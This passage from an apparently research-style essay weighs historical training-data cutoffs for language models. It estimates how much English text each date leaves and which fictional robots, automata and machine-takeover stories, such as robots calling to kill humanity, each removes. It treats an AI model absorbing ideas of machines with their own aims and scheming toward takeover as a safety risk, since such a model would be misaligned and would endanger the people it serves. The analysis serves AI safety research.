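| Talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Choosing familiar subjects made little difference, but the writing style mattered a lot. Talkie trailed Qwen3-4B by 16 points on the original questions and by less than 2 on the rewritten ones. So a good part of its apparent lack of ability is unfamiliarity with modern prose.

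This doesn't make Talkie nearly as capable as a modern model. It has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, which is itself a small model, and predicting what happens next in a kitchen doesn't test the ability to do research. On the original questions, Talkie did only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of its size. On easy school science questions, Talkie got 56% right, compared with 51% for GPT-2 XL and 77% for Qwen3-4B.

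### From 1930 back to 1650

The next table shows progressively earlier cutoffs for an English corpus, each at the end of the year. The amounts of text are rough estimates, based on Talkie's 260 billion tokens and the assumption that its corpus is spread over time like large collections of scanned books. Those collections hold about 60 million words for each year around 1800 and 1.4 billion for each year around 1900. Slightly more than half of the words in American books from before 1930 date from after 1899.

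| Cutoff | What drops out at this step | Which of the six features remain | Text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Nothing | All six | 260 billion (100%) |
| 1919 | *R.U.R.*, *Metropolis* and the modern meaning of "robot" | All six | 220 billion (85%) |
| 1899 | Tik-Tok | All six | 130 billion (49%) |
| 1862 | Butler, Eliot, Savitch, Hadaly, Moxon's automaton and Jevons's logic machine | Moving, calculating, conversing and writing verse. Only Frankenstein's creature clearly has aims, and only brief remarks suggest displacement | 39 billion (15%) |
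| 1817 | *Frankenstein*, Lovelace's notes, Eureka and Darwin | Moving, calculating, conversing, and writing by chance | 9 billion (4%) |
| 1800 | Very little | The same as in 1817 | 6 billion (2%) |
| 1650 | Hobbes, Swift, La Mettrie, and the flute player and chess player | Moving and conversing, with reasoning mostly in beings that gods made | perhaps 1 billion (under 1%) |

The estimate for 1650 has a different basis because collections of scanned books contain so little text from that period. Libraries have paid typists to transcribe about 60,000 English works printed before 1700, totaling more than a billion words. Perhaps half of that dates from 1650 or earlier. Apart from its spelling, this text should be easy to learn from because people transcribed it.

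Moving from 1930 to 1919 looks like the best bargain. It removes robots, including the ones that publish a call to kill humanity, and costs only about 15% of the text. Better transcription could more than make up for that. Going back another twenty years removes Tik-Tok and not much else that matters, and takes a further 90 billion tokens. (Bierce's story about Moxon came out in 1899, so it survives this cutoff too.)

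The 1862 cutoff is the first to remove most of the stories in which machines have aims of their own or take over. The remaining corpus of 39 billion tokens is about the size of GPT-1905's. At 20 training tokens per parameter, it would support a model with 2 billion parameters, or about 8 billion if the model trained on the text four times. But the corpus would still include Darwin's *Origin of Species* and Lovelace's notes, and Butler needed little more than these to write his letter four years after *Origin* was published. A capable enough model might rebuild his argument from them.

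A cutoff in 1842 would remove both and leave about 20 billion tokens. The model would still have some of the ideas involved, such as Lamarck's theory of evolution, published in 1809, and Babbage's plans for calculating engines, which had been in the news since the 1820s. A cutoff in 1817 would also remove Babbage's plans and *Frankenstein*, which was published on 1 January 1818, and leave 9 billion tokens.

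Choosing a cutoff of 1800 over 1817 makes almost no sense for an English corpus. The builder would lose about a third of the text that an 1817 cutoff leaves, just to remove a few reports of exhibitions. Hoffmann published "Automata" and "The Sandman" between those dates, but in German, so an English corpus wouldn't contain them.

Even a 1650 cutoff keeps Homer's golden handmaidens, who understand and speak, and Descartes's account of a machine that can't hold a conversation. Removing both by date alone would require a cutoff before Homer, and no English text is that old.

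How much text an early cutoff removes depends on the language. Liu tested the effect of changing the date by building a version of the Chinese corpus that stopped in 1644. It had 773 million training tokens, 38% fewer than the 1.24 billion in the 1840 version. The English estimates imply that the same change would remove more than nine-tenths of the text. Someone who wanted a very early cutoff might therefore do better in classical Chinese, although the corpus would include the *Liezi*, which describes an artificial man who sings and winks, whichever date they chose.

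Each earlier cutoff also removes science that a user might need. mhla describes GPT-1905 as familiar with Max Planck's early work but not with special relativity. An 1899 cutoff would also remove Planck's quantum theory, an 1862 cutoff the periodic table, and an 1817 cutoff the discovery that an electric current produces magnetism. A model with a 1650 cutoff would have no calculus and hardly any probability theory. For research on AI safety, even a 1930 cutoff is unfortunate, because Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931 and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936.

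Evans suggested training a model on text in chronological order and saving a copy at each date of interest. One training run could then produce models for 1817, 1862, 1899, 1919 and 1930, and a tester could see when the idea of a machine with its own aims first appears in their predictions. Evans expects these models to be slightly worse than models trained separately. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget passages that appear only early in training, so the 1930 model might have lost much of what the 1817 model had learned.

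### Whether old text is enough

In 2022 Adam Jermyn, who later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, considered training a predictor only on text from before some past date. He argued that such models need enormous amounts of data, and that a cutoff before the internet would probably leave too little to train a useful one.

Existing historical models show this was too pessimistic in one respect. Talkie can hold a conversation, and its corpus is nearly as large as the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Levine and colleagues think a trillion tokens would be enough for a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT and which many people found useful.

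But Jermyn wanted a predictor that could produce new research on AI safety, and for that purpose his objection still looks right. GPT-3.5 couldn't do such research, and a trillion tokens is less than 3% of what Qwen3 trained on. By the 20-token rule, four passes over a trillion tokens would support a model with 200 billion parameters, but it would still train on far less varied text than a modern model does. Evans estimated that a large model needs perhaps 50 trillion words, and no library has anything close to that from before 1931.

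The shortage may matter less than you would expect from these totals. Evans points out that much of the best material for science and forecasting survives even from 1900, and that the missing text is mostly casual writing like today's Reddit posts. Some practical knowledge is missing too, because engineers in 1800 knew a great deal that they never wrote down. Darwin and Babbage did original work after reading far less than 260 billion tokens, so the limit comes from present training methods and could change if they improve.

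For now, the cutoff dates that remove the most ideas about machines also produce the weakest models. A model trained on 9 billion tokens from before 1818 would have learned little about scheming machines, but it also couldn't write what a superintelligent machine would write. Models that might be dangerous need hundreds of billions of tokens, and in English that means including text from the late nineteenth century. That text includes Samuel Butler's writing about machines unless someone removes it by hand.
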